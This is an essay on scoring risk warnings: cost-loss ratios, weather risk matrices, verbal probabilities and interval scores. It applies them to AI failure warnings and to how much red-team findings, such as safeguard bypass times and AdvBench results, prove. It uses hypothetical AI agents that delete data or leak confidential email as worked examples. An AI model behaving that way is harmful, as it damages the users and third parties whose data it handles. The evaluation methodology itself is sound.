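Probabilities have the same advantage in weather forecasting. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a single forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread gives a probability. For unusually warm weather one day ahead, the single forecast had value for ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.71.

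Richardson points out that, in this model, the Brier skill score equals the overall value of a forecast to a population of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Reporter C's 0.29 is an average over such a population. But real users' ratios probably aren't spread evenly. The few studies Richardson found put the ratio at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

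When most readers have low ratios, the Brier skill score can make a useful forecast of a rare event look worthless. Richardson gives the example of five-day-ahead forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened about 2% of the time. Their Brier skill score was only 0.06, but users with the most favourable ratio got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. A red-team report on a rare but damaging failure could be as valuable to a few operators, but a reader who looked only at its skill score would dismiss it.

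### Precautions that are right every time

For an operator with a ratio below 1.1%, the best policy is to protect every deployment, whatever reporter C writes. Reporter A's warnings about all 1,000 would have led this operator to the right action, but they add nothing, because the operator could have chosen the same policy from the base rate alone.

Road gritting is a real example of a precaution that is nearly always worthwhile. *Relative Economic Value (REV)*, a tutorial for the open-source forecast-checking package scores, uses figures that Thornes published in 2002 for a stretch of British motorway. Gritting cost £20,000 a night, and a frosty night without grit cost £160,000. Frost came on 33 of 77 nights, so never gritting would have cost £5.28 million and always gritting £1.54 million. Following the frost forecasts cost £1.34 million.

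Nearly all of the saving came from a rule that needs no forecast. The forecasts were right on 67 of 77 nights but saved only another £200,000, or 22.7% of what perfect forecasts would have saved. Their four misses alone cost £640,000.

The tutorial then replaces the yes-or-no forecasts with invented probabilities. On 13 nights the forecast gave a 10% chance of frost, and frost came on three of them, or 23%. A road manager with a ratio of 12.5% who trusted the 10% figure would not grit the roads on those nights. Gritting on those nights as well would raise the total saving from £200,000 to £420,000. A fairly small calibration error near the reader's threshold can therefore be expensive.

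A constant probability can also be worth paying for if it corrects a false belief. An operator with a ratio of 2% who still assumes the previous version's rate of 1% would protect nothing and lose 50L. If she believed reporter B's figure of 5%, she would protect everything and pay 20L.

None of this gives a tester a reason to inflate a probability. CAWCR notes that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss is very costly, as with fog at airports. This makes sense if the forecaster can only say yes or no. If she can publish a probability, she can report the one she believes, and the airport can choose to act even when it is low.

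A forecaster who has to give a single number is in a similar position. *The FIxed Risk Multicategorical (FIRM) Score*, from scores, simulates a wind-warning service in which a miss is penalized more than twice as heavily as a false alarm. Adding 5% to every forecast wind speed lowered the average penalty from 0.085 to 0.076 because it prevented some misses. Readers who don't know about such an adjustment may add their own margin on top.

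The cost-loss model leaves a lot out. It assumes operators care only about average expense, so it doesn't fit a small company that would go bankrupt if it lost one database. It allows only full protection or none, whereas a real operator might start with backups and add a sandbox later. The loss may also fall on someone else. If the agent deletes customers' files and the operator doesn't have to compensate them, the operator's L is too small and her threshold too high. According to the scores tutorial, the most serious limitation is that real figures for costs and losses hardly exist.

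### Severity, certainty and the bottom row

Public warnings serve thousands of readers with different ratios, and they usually have a few colour-coded levels. Many weather services choose the level from a *risk matrix*, a grid of severity against likelihood. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology explain how to build one that a forecaster can fill in only one way, and how to score it.

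The main example is a warning service for heavy rain in Sydney. It has three severity categories, for more than 100 mm, 150 mm and 200 mm of rain in 24 hours. These are nested, so a day with 220 mm counts in all three. The four certainty categories are "unlikely" (below 10%), "possible" (10% to 40%), "likely" (40% to 70%) and "very likely" (70% or more).

A *forecast directive* is the rule that turns a forecaster's probabilities into an entry in the matrix. Here, the forecaster must choose the certainty category that contains her probability for each severity category. Suppose she thinks there is a 66% chance of more than 100 mm. She marks "likely" in that column and "possible" for both 150 mm and 200 mm. Each cell has a colour, and the service issues the highest warning among the marked cells, which here is orange.

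Nesting prevents one way that a more threatening forecast can produce a lower warning. Suppose the categories for moderate, severe and extreme rain were separate, and a forecaster gave each of them 9%. All three would be "unlikely", so the service would issue no warning. If another forecaster gave moderate rain 11% and the others zero, the service would issue a yellow warning, even though the first forecaster sees a 27% chance of at least moderate rain and the second only 11%.

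Taggart and Wilke also require every cell in the lowest certainty row to mean "no warning", however severe the event. That row includes probabilities at or near zero, so any warning colour in it would apply every day. The UK Met Office's published matrix breaks this rule because some cells in its bottom row are yellow. Its lowest likelihood category covers everything below 20%, down to zero. Read literally, the matrix puts the whole country under a permanent yellow warning, since severe weather is always at least "unlikely".

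Taggart and Wilke acknowledge that the Met Office doesn't issue perpetual warnings in practice. Its forecasters warn only when there is some small positive likelihood, and the software that suggests a first level to them applies the same condition. The fault is in the published rule, but it could still matter to an outsider who tried to check the warnings against that rule.

The United States had a permanent terrorism warning. Its colour-coded threat level changed 17 times in eight years but never fell to either of the two lowest levels, according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level*. The foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that this made people apathetic and that the alerts gave them nothing to do. In 2011 the government replaced the system with one whose alerts have an expiry date. The Village of Bensenville's *NTAS National Terrorist Advisory System*,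 a local notice about the change, says there "will not be a constant NTAS Alert".

Many risk registers for AI systems use a similar grid. Like the Met Office's, a yellow cell for "unlikely but catastrophic" lets the issuer include any imaginable disaster without having tested anything. If the lowest row can't trigger a warning, an issuer who wants to warn about a catastrophe has to claim that its probability exceeds a stated figure. That figure can be very low, such as one in a thousand, if the loss is large enough.

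The rule allows some permanent warnings. If the risk is above the threshold in every deployment, the matrix will correctly give the same colour every month. It would then be better to make the precaution a default, for instance by shipping the agent with its sandbox on, and to keep warnings for the deployments that need more.

### Scoring a warning level

For each severity category, the Sydney forecaster decides whether her probability is above or below 10%, 40% and 70%. Taggart and Wilke score each of these nine decisions separately. At a threshold *p*, the penalty is *p* for a false alarm, 1 − *p* for a miss, and zero for a correct decision.

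The penalties make it best to answer honestly. Suppose she believes the probability is *q*. If she places it above the threshold, her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*), and if she places it below, it is (1 − *p*)*q*. The first minus the second is *p* − *q*, so "above" has the lower expected penalty exactly when *q* is greater than *p*.

*A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) ties these penalties to the cost-loss model. A user who responds to a false alarm wastes C. A user who suffers a miss loses L but would have paid C even with perfect knowledge, so the mistake costs L − C. Dividing both by L gives penalties of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the cost-loss ratio. With a ratio of 5%, reporter C's 60 false alarms and 10 misses carry a total penalty of 12.5 in units of L, which is the gap between 15L and 2.5L in the table.

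In the Sydney example, 136 mm of rain fell, which is more than 100 mm but less than 150 mm or 200 mm. The forecaster had marked "likely" for 100 mm, which put her correctly above the 10% and 40% thresholds but below 70%, for a penalty of 0.3. She had marked "possible" for both 150 mm and 200 mm, and each adds 0.1 because she had gone above the 10% threshold for an event that didn't happen. Her total penalty is 0.5. A forecaster who marked "unlikely" in all three columns would receive 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3, or 1.8, for missing the 100 mm. One who marked "very likely" throughout would receive no penalty for 100 mm but 1.2 for each of the other two, or 2.4 in total.

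Taggart and Wilke call this total the *risk matrix score*. It gives the nine decisions equal weight here, but a service can weight them differently. Their *warning score* gives weight only to the decisions that can change the colour of the final warning. A lower score is better on both measures.

A simulation tested the two scores on a warning service for dangerous heat, with six forecasters and a million independent days. Each day's temperature combined a large seasonal part, a smaller part for that day's broad weather pattern and a still smaller local part. The severity thresholds were 35, 37 and 40 °C, and the certainty thresholds were 10%, 30% and 50%.

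| Forecaster | What the forecaster knows and does | Risk matrix score | Warning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeverWarnNate | Knows only the long-run climate; follows the directive | 0.4178 | 0.2267 |
| SeasonalSam | Knows the seasonal part; follows the directive | 0.1882 | 0.0984 |
| SynopticSally | Knows the seasonal part and the weather pattern; follows the directive | 0.0658 | 0.0333 |
| RiskAverseRick | Knows what Sally knows; warns at 5%, 20% and 40% | 0.0689 | 0.0350 |
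| RiskTolerantReena | Knows what Sally knows; warns at 20%, 40% and 60% | 0.0693 | 0.0352 |
| PlayfulPranay | Knows what Sally knows; issues the same colours but often marks the wrong certainty | 0.2175 | 0.0333 |

Nate never warns because even the mildest of the three events has a base rate of 9.3%, just under the lowest threshold. The simulation had no forecaster who always warned, but one who marked "very likely" in every column every day would have averaged a penalty of about 2.5, six times Nate's.

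Rick has the same information as Sally but over-warns, and his score is about 5% worse. Sam, who follows the directive but knows less, scores almost three times as badly as Sally. The score therefore rewards finding things out far more than it punishes moderate over-warning. A million simulated days are enough to show the difference between Rick and Sally, but a record of a few dozen AI failures would not be.

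Pranay's scores show that he could game the scheme by writing "very likely" where he believes "likely", if the colour stays the same. The warning score doesn't penalise him, but the risk matrix score puts him behind Sam. A service that wants its stated probabilities to be accurate has to score them as well as the colours.

Before Taggart and Wilke's matrix, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths proposed a simpler scheme, the *FIRM* (fixed risk multicategorical) *score*, which applies one probability threshold at every severity level. They wanted a fixed threshold because common scores shift it without anyone deciding to. Under the critical success index, for example, the best threshold depends on the forecaster's record. It is about 27% for reporter C and about 5% for reporter A, who warned everybody. A less skilful forecaster therefore scores best by warning at lower risks.

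Targets can create worse incentives. The Bureau of Meteorology's fire-weather service aims for a hit rate of at least 70% and a false alarm ratio of at most 40% each year. Taggart and colleagues show that if, late in the year, the hit rate is comfortably high but too many warnings have been false, the service can best meet its targets by warning only when a fire-weather event is almost certain. An AI developer with an annual limit on false alarms would have the same incentive.

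They also tried the FIRM score on two years of rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. An automated system and the bureau's meteorologists scored almost the same, but the meteorologists missed 178 of the 524 heavy-rain events and raised 531 false alarms, while the automated system missed 296 and raised 205. A single total would hide this difference, so the penalties for misses and false alarms are worth publishing separately.

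### A three-level service for the agent

A similar service could cover the invented agent. Suppose that an independent tester issues a warning for each deployment at the start of the month, and that there are three nested kinds of damage:

- the agent deletes or overwrites data that the user did not mention
- it does so, and the operator can't restore the data within a day
- the damage also spreads to systems that belong to someone else

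Operators are advised to make extra backups after a yellow warning, remove write access to live data after an orange one, and switch the agent off after a red one. Suppose operators judge a miss to be 9 times as bad as a false alarm for the first kind of damage, 19 times for the second and 99 times for the third. If a miss is *k* times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + *k*), which gives 10%, 5% and 1%.

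| Probability | Any data loss | Not restorable within a day | Spreads to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | yellow | orange | red |
| 5% to 10% | none | orange | red |
| 1% to 5% | none | none | red |
| below 1% | none | none | none |

For each of the 100 deployments that reporter C named, the tester puts the probabilities at 40%, 8% and 0.5%, so the service issues an orange warning. For the other 900, the probabilities are 1.1%, 0.1% and 0.05%, and the service issues no warning.

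By the end of the month, 40 of the 100 have lost data, 8 of them beyond quick repair. Ten of the 900 have lost data, one of them beyond quick repair, and nothing has spread. If the three thresholds have weights of 1, 3 and 10, the tester's penalties add up to about 32. The total would be about 71 for a tester who never warned and about 344 for one who issued a red warning to everybody.

These totals depend on the ratios and the weights, so it matters who chooses them. Taggart and Wilke want a warning service to settle them with its users and other key stakeholders. In one of their examples, the residents of an imaginary river town decide that missing a flood that closes the school is three times as bad as a false alarm, which sets the threshold for that warning at 25%. For the agent, the operators and the people whose data they hold should choose. The tester and the developer can advise on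 what is measurable, but they have their own losses to avoid. This is also a reason not to borrow the thresholds that AI companies set for their models' capabilities.

Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, show how much the warnings that best serve the issuer can differ from those that best serve readers. They wrote two hypothetical tables of losses for rain warnings in Devon, one for a member of the public and one for the forecaster. A red warning before a day of very little rain counted as a loss of 25 points for the public, from wasted precautions, and 70 for the forecaster, from embarrassment. They then used the same probabilities to work out the best warning rule for each table. The public's rule called for a red warning in the three highest of eight forecast categories, while the forecaster's rule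 never called for one.

Economou and colleagues recommend publishing such tables so that users can criticise them. They say an agency is "on shaky ground" if it can't put numbers on the losses and submit them to outside scrutiny.

The service also has to fix the thresholds and weights before anyone issues a warning, and tell the forecasters what they are. When one forecaster knows much more than another, the weights may hardly matter. *The Risk Matrix Score* reruns the heat simulation for Nate, Sam and Sally with heavier weights on the higher warnings, and the three finish in the same order. Real forecasts can be closer in quality. Taggart and Wilke scored rain forecasts for Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which hit Queensland in December 2023, against 177 rain gauges. On the day itself, one European forecast beat a policy of never warning under one set of weights and lost to it under the four others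 they tried, so a developer who could choose the weights afterwards could have reported either result.

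## Turning a written risk claim into one that can be checked

To score a warning, a judge needs a probability and an event that an outsider could recognise. Most warnings about AI failures give neither, so someone has to rewrite them first. A good rewrite makes the claim easier to prove wrong without adding unnecessary details.

### How much a claim rules out

In Vienna in 1919, the young philosopher Karl Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. Popper (1962), in *Science*, recalls that when Adler said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience", he replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. Adler's theory would have fitted any case, and could explain a man who drowns a child just as well as a man who dies trying to save one.

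Einstein's theory of gravity implied that stars near the sun would look slightly out of place during an eclipse. Astronomers could have refuted it by finding the stars where everyone before Einstein would have expected them. Popper concluded that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and he called it "a typical soothsayer's trick" to predict things too vaguely to fail.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that the more information a statement contains, the more ways it can be false, so an informative claim is less probable beforehand. Readers who gave a claim probability *p* beforehand gain log₂(1/*p*) bits of information when they learn that it is true. A claim they thought 99% likely yields about 0.015 bits, and one they thought 5% likely yields about 4.3. They would need about 300 independent 99% claims to learn as much as from a single 5% claim.

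Improbability alone is a bad thing to reward. An issuer could take the claim "the agent will destroy data at this site", which has a 5% base rate, and add "and the first loss will be on a Tuesday". If losses are equally common on every day of the week, the addition raises the claim's information content from 4.3 bits to 7.1 without making the warning more useful. Wild falsehoods are even less probable. Popper wanted claims that were improbable beforehand and close to the truth.

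The logarithmic score removes the reward for padding a claim with irrelevant detail because it compares the forecaster's probability with the base rate for the same claim. Suppose a tester correctly puts the risk of a loss at one site at 40%, against a base rate of 5%. Her expected gain is 0.80 bits. If she adds that the loss will start on a Tuesday, her probability has to fall to 5.7%, and the base rate falls to 0.7%. She still gains 3 bits if the claim comes true, but that is a seventh as likely, and her expected gain falls to 0.10 bits. A detail such as "outside a sandbox" earns credit because the tester knows that it changes the risk.

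### What readers take "likely" to mean

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate said that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

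The misunderstanding can affect decisions. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the plan to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of working, but they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". He took that as favourable (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

Kent proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take about 5 points. He gave no number to "possible" or its synonyms "may", "might" and "could", and wrote that it is possible for any horse in a race to win, however poor its chances. He wanted analysts to keep these words for important events whose chances they couldn't estimate, and he warned that readers who met them too often would stop paying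 attention. In Kent's usage, the warning "the agent may take harmful actions" doesn't indicate how likely those actions are.

Later studies found that readers still interpret words like "likely" differently. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, found that some users read "likely" as less than 10% and others as 100%. Forecasters disagreed too, with ten of the 19 taking it to mean 50% or less. One took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The study suggests that some forecasters regard even 10% as a high probability for an avalanche. AI testers may also regard a low probability as high when a failure is rare but severe.

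Some words are read more consistently. In the survey *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of respondents put "likely" between 65% and 75%. Words for small risks may cause more trouble in AI warnings. A systematic review of health studies, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average. If a developer used the word for a failure that occurs in one conversation in 100,000, that average interpretation would be 10,000 times too high. Readers could similarly misread the "low" and "moderate" risk levels in company reports.

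Putting a number in the warning itself is safer than relying on an official glossary alone. Glossaries can differ. NATO defines "likely" as 60% to 90%, while the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines it as 66% to 100%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. People also often ignore such definitions, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities*.

### What rounding costs

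Expressing a probability in words loses information even when everyone agrees on what the words mean, because a few phrases have to cover the whole range from 0% to 100%. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 percentage forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They sorted the forecasts into the bins that common phrases imply, replaced each with the midpoint of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. The top 2% of performers each year were called "superforecasters".

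| Scale | Average rise in Brier score, all forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bins, as with "we assess" | 31% | 15% | 562% |
| Three bins: low, moderate and high confidence | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Seven unequal bins, US intelligence standard of 2015 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6% |

Rounding to any of the scales made forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most. Their percentage losses look extreme partly because their original error scores were close to zero. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen has an error score of 0.0004. Rounding it to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two bins, raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times as high. Rounding to a good seven-step scale made ordinary forecasters only slightly less accurate.

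The unequal scale did better for superforecasters because its outer bins are narrow. Narrow outer bins matter for AI failures because many of these failures are rare. With seven equal bins, a risk of 0.1% and one of 14% would get the same word, although most operators would need different precautions for them. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

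The study may not apply to AI warnings about the distant future. Volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and the organisers accepted only questions precise enough to judge afterwards. The volunteers also never chose words themselves.

### Readers prefer a narrow miss

An issuer can be vague with numbers too. The claim "Between 0% and 90% of deployments will lose data" is about as safe from being proved wrong as "Deployments may lose data". Psychologist Ilan Yaniv and statistician Dean Foster studied how people judge such ranges and described a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, since a wider range is more likely to be right but gives the reader less information.

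*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three experiments in which participants ranked estimates by preference. For one question, participants learned that 159 countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, then compared the estimates "140–150" and "50–300". About 90% preferred 140–150, although only the wider range contained the answer.

Yaniv and Foster proposed a formula to predict these preferences, which Isengildina and Mattos (2015) restate in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*:

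*L* = |*t* − *m*| ÷ *g* + *w* ln *g*

Here *t* is the true value, *m* is the middle of the range, *g* is its width and *w* is the weight on informativeness, originally 0.74. People should prefer the estimate with the lower *L*. The range 140–150 is 10 wide and its middle is 14 away from *t*, so *L* is 1.4 + 1.7, or 3.1. For 50–300, *L* is 0.06 + 4.09, or about 4.15.

The formula describes what readers like, and an issuer who tried to please them would give ranges that miss the truth most of the time. For a given *m*, the average *L* is lowest when the width is the expected error divided by *w*, or 1.35 times the expected error. If errors follow a bell curve, a range of that width contains the truth only about 41% of the time.

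In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 43 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure contained the truth. The ranges contained it 43% of the time. The median student's ranges would have had to be 17 times wider to reach 95%. Yaniv and Foster suggest the ranges were too narrow partly because readers notice at once whether an estimate is informative but find out only later whether it was accurate.

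Readers care somewhat about whether a range contains the truth. Isengildina and Mattos asked 39 students what they would pay for share-price forecasts, starting from a $30 forecast. The students would pay about $4 more for a range that contained the final price than for one with the same error and width that missed it.

According to Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), people who know very little still tend to give answers that are too precise, but they do this less if they can answer "don't know". A form for AI warnings should therefore let a tester write "not measured" beside any entry.

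### A score for ranges

The *interval score* penalises both width and error, and it gives issuers no reason to please readers with false precision. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. The forecaster gives a range from *l* to *u* and states how confident she is that it will contain the outcome. If she is 90% confident, α is the remaining 10%, or 0.1. Her penalty is

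(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range.

With a 90% range, every unit of width costs 1 and every unit of a miss costs 20. Suppose three testers each give a 90% range for how many of 100 deployments without a sandbox will lose data in the first month:

| Range | Penalty if 40 lose data | If 45 do | If 12 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
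| 32 to 48 | 16 | 16 | 416 |
| 39 to 41 | 2 | 82 | 542 |

The tester who wrote "0 to 100" can't be wrong, but receives a penalty of 100 every time. That range is a good choice only for someone who has almost no idea what will happen.

The score is proper because of how it weighs width against misses. If a tester raises the top of her range by one, her penalty for width rises by 1, and her penalty for missing falls by 20 if the count turns out higher than the new top. The change lowers her expected penalty as long as she puts the chance of such a count above 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the bottom, so her best range leaves out 5% at each end, which makes it her honest 90% range.

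If the tester is sure that the rate is 40% and that the deployments fail independently, that range is 32 to 48, and her expected penalty is about 20. The expected penalty rises to 31 if she halves the width of the range to 36–44, and to 32 if she doubles it to 24–56.

The score also casts doubt on the idea that Yaniv and Foster's participants were simply wrong, because a near miss can be the better estimate if its author didn't claim to be very sure. If the ranges are treated as 90% ranges, 140–150 gets a penalty of 10 + 20 × 9, or 190, which is lower than the 250 for the range that contained the answer. If they are treated as 95% ranges, each unit of a miss adds 40 to the penalty, so the narrow range gets 370 and does worse than the wide one.

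Risk claims have to be scored in suitable units. A claim that a failure affects "0% to 1%" of conversations is only one percentage point wide, so it looks precise even if the true rate is 1 in 100,000. The scoring rule in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) stays proper if the judge uses the logarithm of the rate. A range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 then has a width of two powers of ten. An issuer could no longer use zero as the lower bound, because the range would be infinitely wide. The judge would also need a separate rule for cases where nobody observes a failure.

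### One warning, field by field

Take an invented AI assistant that reads and answers email for a company's staff. Its supplier warns that "the assistant may disclose confidential information". A tester who has studied it could replace this with the following entries, whose figures are also invented:

| Field | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 2.1 of the assistant, with the supplier's default settings |
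| Conditions | Accounts where it can read the whole mailbox and send replies without a person's approval |
| Behaviour | It sends an outsider text or a file from a message that the outsider never received, and the user did not ask it to |
| Rate | At least once in 4% of these accounts (90% range: 2% to 6%), and in 0.2% of accounts where a person approves each reply |
| Period | The first 30 days after installation |
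| Severity | About one leak in ten includes pay, contracts or customer records, and the rest are mostly schedules and internal chat |
| What would count against it | An audit of at least 500 such accounts finds leaks in fewer than 2% or more than 6%, or finds that they are just as common with approval switched on |
| Action | Require approval for any account that handles pay, contracts or customer records |

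Each entry removes an excuse. Without a version number, the supplier could answer a bad audit by saying the tester meant an older release. Without a period, a warning that has not come true could always come true later. The rate needs a unit because 4% of accounts might be only one email in 20,000, and a supplier could quote whichever sounded better.

The second rate, for accounts with approval, is evidence that the recommended action would help. If the tester had measured only accounts without approval, she would have to write "not measured" here, and her recommendation would be a guess.

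The size of the audit matters too. If the true rate is exactly 4%, an audit of 500 accounts will find a rate outside the range of 2% to 6% less than 2% of the time, while an audit of 50 accounts will do so more than a quarter of the time. A supplier could run a small audit in the hope of discrediting the warning, or confirm it by repeating small audits until one found a rate within that range.

The tester also has to show that her evidence supports the claim as written. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its example is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but gives little support to the claim that the model has general reasoning abilities.

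Warnings can be too broad in the same way. If the tester's 4% comes from 300 mailboxes that she filled with invented messages, she has measured leaks only from those test mailboxes. She can still forecast leaks from real ones, but she should call this a forecast and probably widen the range.

### What rewriting can lose

Readers who skim may miss a precise warning. Kent's opponents, whom he nicknamed "the poets", argued that many people read for the general idea and would not take in carefully chosen odds. Kent admitted this and deplored it. To reach these readers, the supplier can open with a plain sentence, such as "this assistant sometimes sends private messages to outsiders", and put the fields underneath.

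Filling in every field can also make guesses look like measurements. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* recommends giving the number anyway and saying how firm it is. "4%, from 12 leaks in 300 test accounts" and "4%, my guess after an afternoon's use" would get the same score for the same outcome, but a reader should be quicker to abandon the guess when new evidence arrives.

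A tester may also drop a worry because she can't put it into the form. For instance, she might suspect that the assistant slowly makes staff careless about what they write, but have no idea how to count that. Popper thought untestable ideas could still have value. He expected much of what Freud and Adler said to prove important, and thought nearly all scientific theories had started as myths. The same problem arises on a much larger scale with some warnings of AI catastrophe.

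Such worries can go in a separate list under Kent's unmodified "possible", and whoever lists them can't claim credit if they come true. The list should be short, because naming every failure anyone can imagine would turn it back into a safe warning.

### Whether the claim came true

Even a detailed claim leaves room for argument. The assistant might paraphrase a salary table without copying it, or send a contract that the outsider had already received from someone else. A user might have written "send her whatever she needs". The supplier would want to exclude all three cases and the tester would want to include them, and the wording could support either position.

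Popper thought people attached to a theory can always rescue it by reinterpreting the theory or the evidence. He accused Marx's followers of doing this after some of Marx's predictions failed. He proposed that people agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. For the email assistant, the tester and the supplier could mark a few dozen borderline examples before the audit starts, then have an outsider mark the real cases the same way.

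They should also agree on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a single observation can't settle whether a theory is right, because the observation or a background assumption may be wrong. An audit that finds leaks in 1% of accounts could mean that the tester exaggerated, or that the logs don't record attachments. If the supplier refuses to hand over the logs, the claim should count as unresolved. Otherwise a supplier could make any tester look wrong by withholding evidence.

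Some companies will read the warning and switch on approval mid-month. Their accounts then no longer meet the stated conditions, so a low number of leaks in them isn't evidence against the 4% figure. The auditor can include data from each account only up to the day approval was switched on, provided that this rule is set before anyone has seen the results.

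## How much a red-team report can show

A red-team report describes what has already happened, so its statements are usually easier to check than a forecast, but readers want to know how the model will behave with other people. "We got the model to give harmful instructions" can be specific, true and repeatable, but it helps a reader no more than "may take harmful actions" if the testers would have got the same result from any model.

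### When a finding is informative

Suppose a model is either dangerous or acceptable, by a standard fixed before the test. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the testers' procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model, and *q*₀ the chance that it elicits harm from an acceptable one. A finding is then *q*₁/*q*₀ times as probable if the model is dangerous. This is its *likelihood ratio*, and a reader who learns of the finding should multiply the odds by it:

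new odds of danger = old odds of danger × *q*₁/*q*₀.

Suppose a reader puts the chance of danger at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 9, and a finding raises the reader's estimate to 50%. If *q*₀ is instead 0.85, the ratio is only 1.06, and the estimate rises to 10.5%.

Each bit of evidence doubles the odds that a model is dangerous, or halves them if the result favours the acceptable model. The finding provides 3.17 bits in the first case and 0.08 in the second. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, chose both pairs of values as illustrations and did not measure them on any real procedure. Both procedures succeed against 90% of dangerous models, so a reader can't tell from that figure alone which one the testers used.

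Real testing can come close to the second case. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute's testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested, so they could give the warning "we broke the model" about all of them. The effort required varied, however. For two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to get past the other's. The warning "we broke it within an hour" would therefore have distinguished the two systems.

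A report can also lose information by omitting failed attempts. Suppose testers run ten independent campaigns with the better of Kaur's two procedures and publish only that they broke the model. At least one of the ten would succeed 65% of the time against an acceptable model and practically always against a dangerous one, so the finding is worth 0.6 bits instead of 3.17. If the testers also reported that the other nine campaigns failed, readers should conclude that the model is acceptable, because a dangerous one would almost never withstand nine of ten campaigns.

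Some findings are useful even if they barely change these odds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", revealing bad behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. A developer can repair a fault after seeing one reproducible example, regardless of how many other models share the fault.

One example is also strong evidence on the narrower question of whether a model can produce a certain output at all. If the procedure would wrongly report such an output 5% of the time, Kaur's formula gives a reproduced example a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05, or 20. When the output is rare, a clean result is almost no evidence that the model can't produce it, because even a model that can produce it seldom will.

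### When a clean result is informative

A result is clean if the testers elicited no harm. Over *n* independent trials, its likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

The ratio is below 1 whenever *q*₁ is larger than *q*₀, so a clean result lowers the odds of danger. A single clean campaign gives 3.17 bits of reassurance when *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, but only 0.58 bits when *q*₀ is 0.85.

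Kaur applies the formula to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests used to test whether models comply. Each request counts as one trial. Kaur assumes that a dangerous model gives harmful replies at some rate *p* and that an acceptable model does so at half that rate, because 50% is the reduction that safety reports most often claim.

At a harm rate of 0.1%, even the dangerous model complies with only one request in 1,000, so it has a good chance of passing 520 trials without a failure. A result with no failures has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, or 0.375 bits, and lowers a reader's probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 44%. A result with one failure has a ratio of 1.54, or 0.625 bits, and raises that probability from 50% to 61%. The table gives both results at other rates.

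| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Clean sheet | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits towards acceptable | 2.77 bits towards acceptable |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits towards acceptable | 0.88 bits towards acceptable |
| 0.2% | 0.75 bits towards acceptable | 0.25 bits towards dangerous |
| 0.1% | 0.375 bits towards acceptable | 0.625 bits towards dangerous |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits towards acceptable | 0.96 bits towards dangerous |

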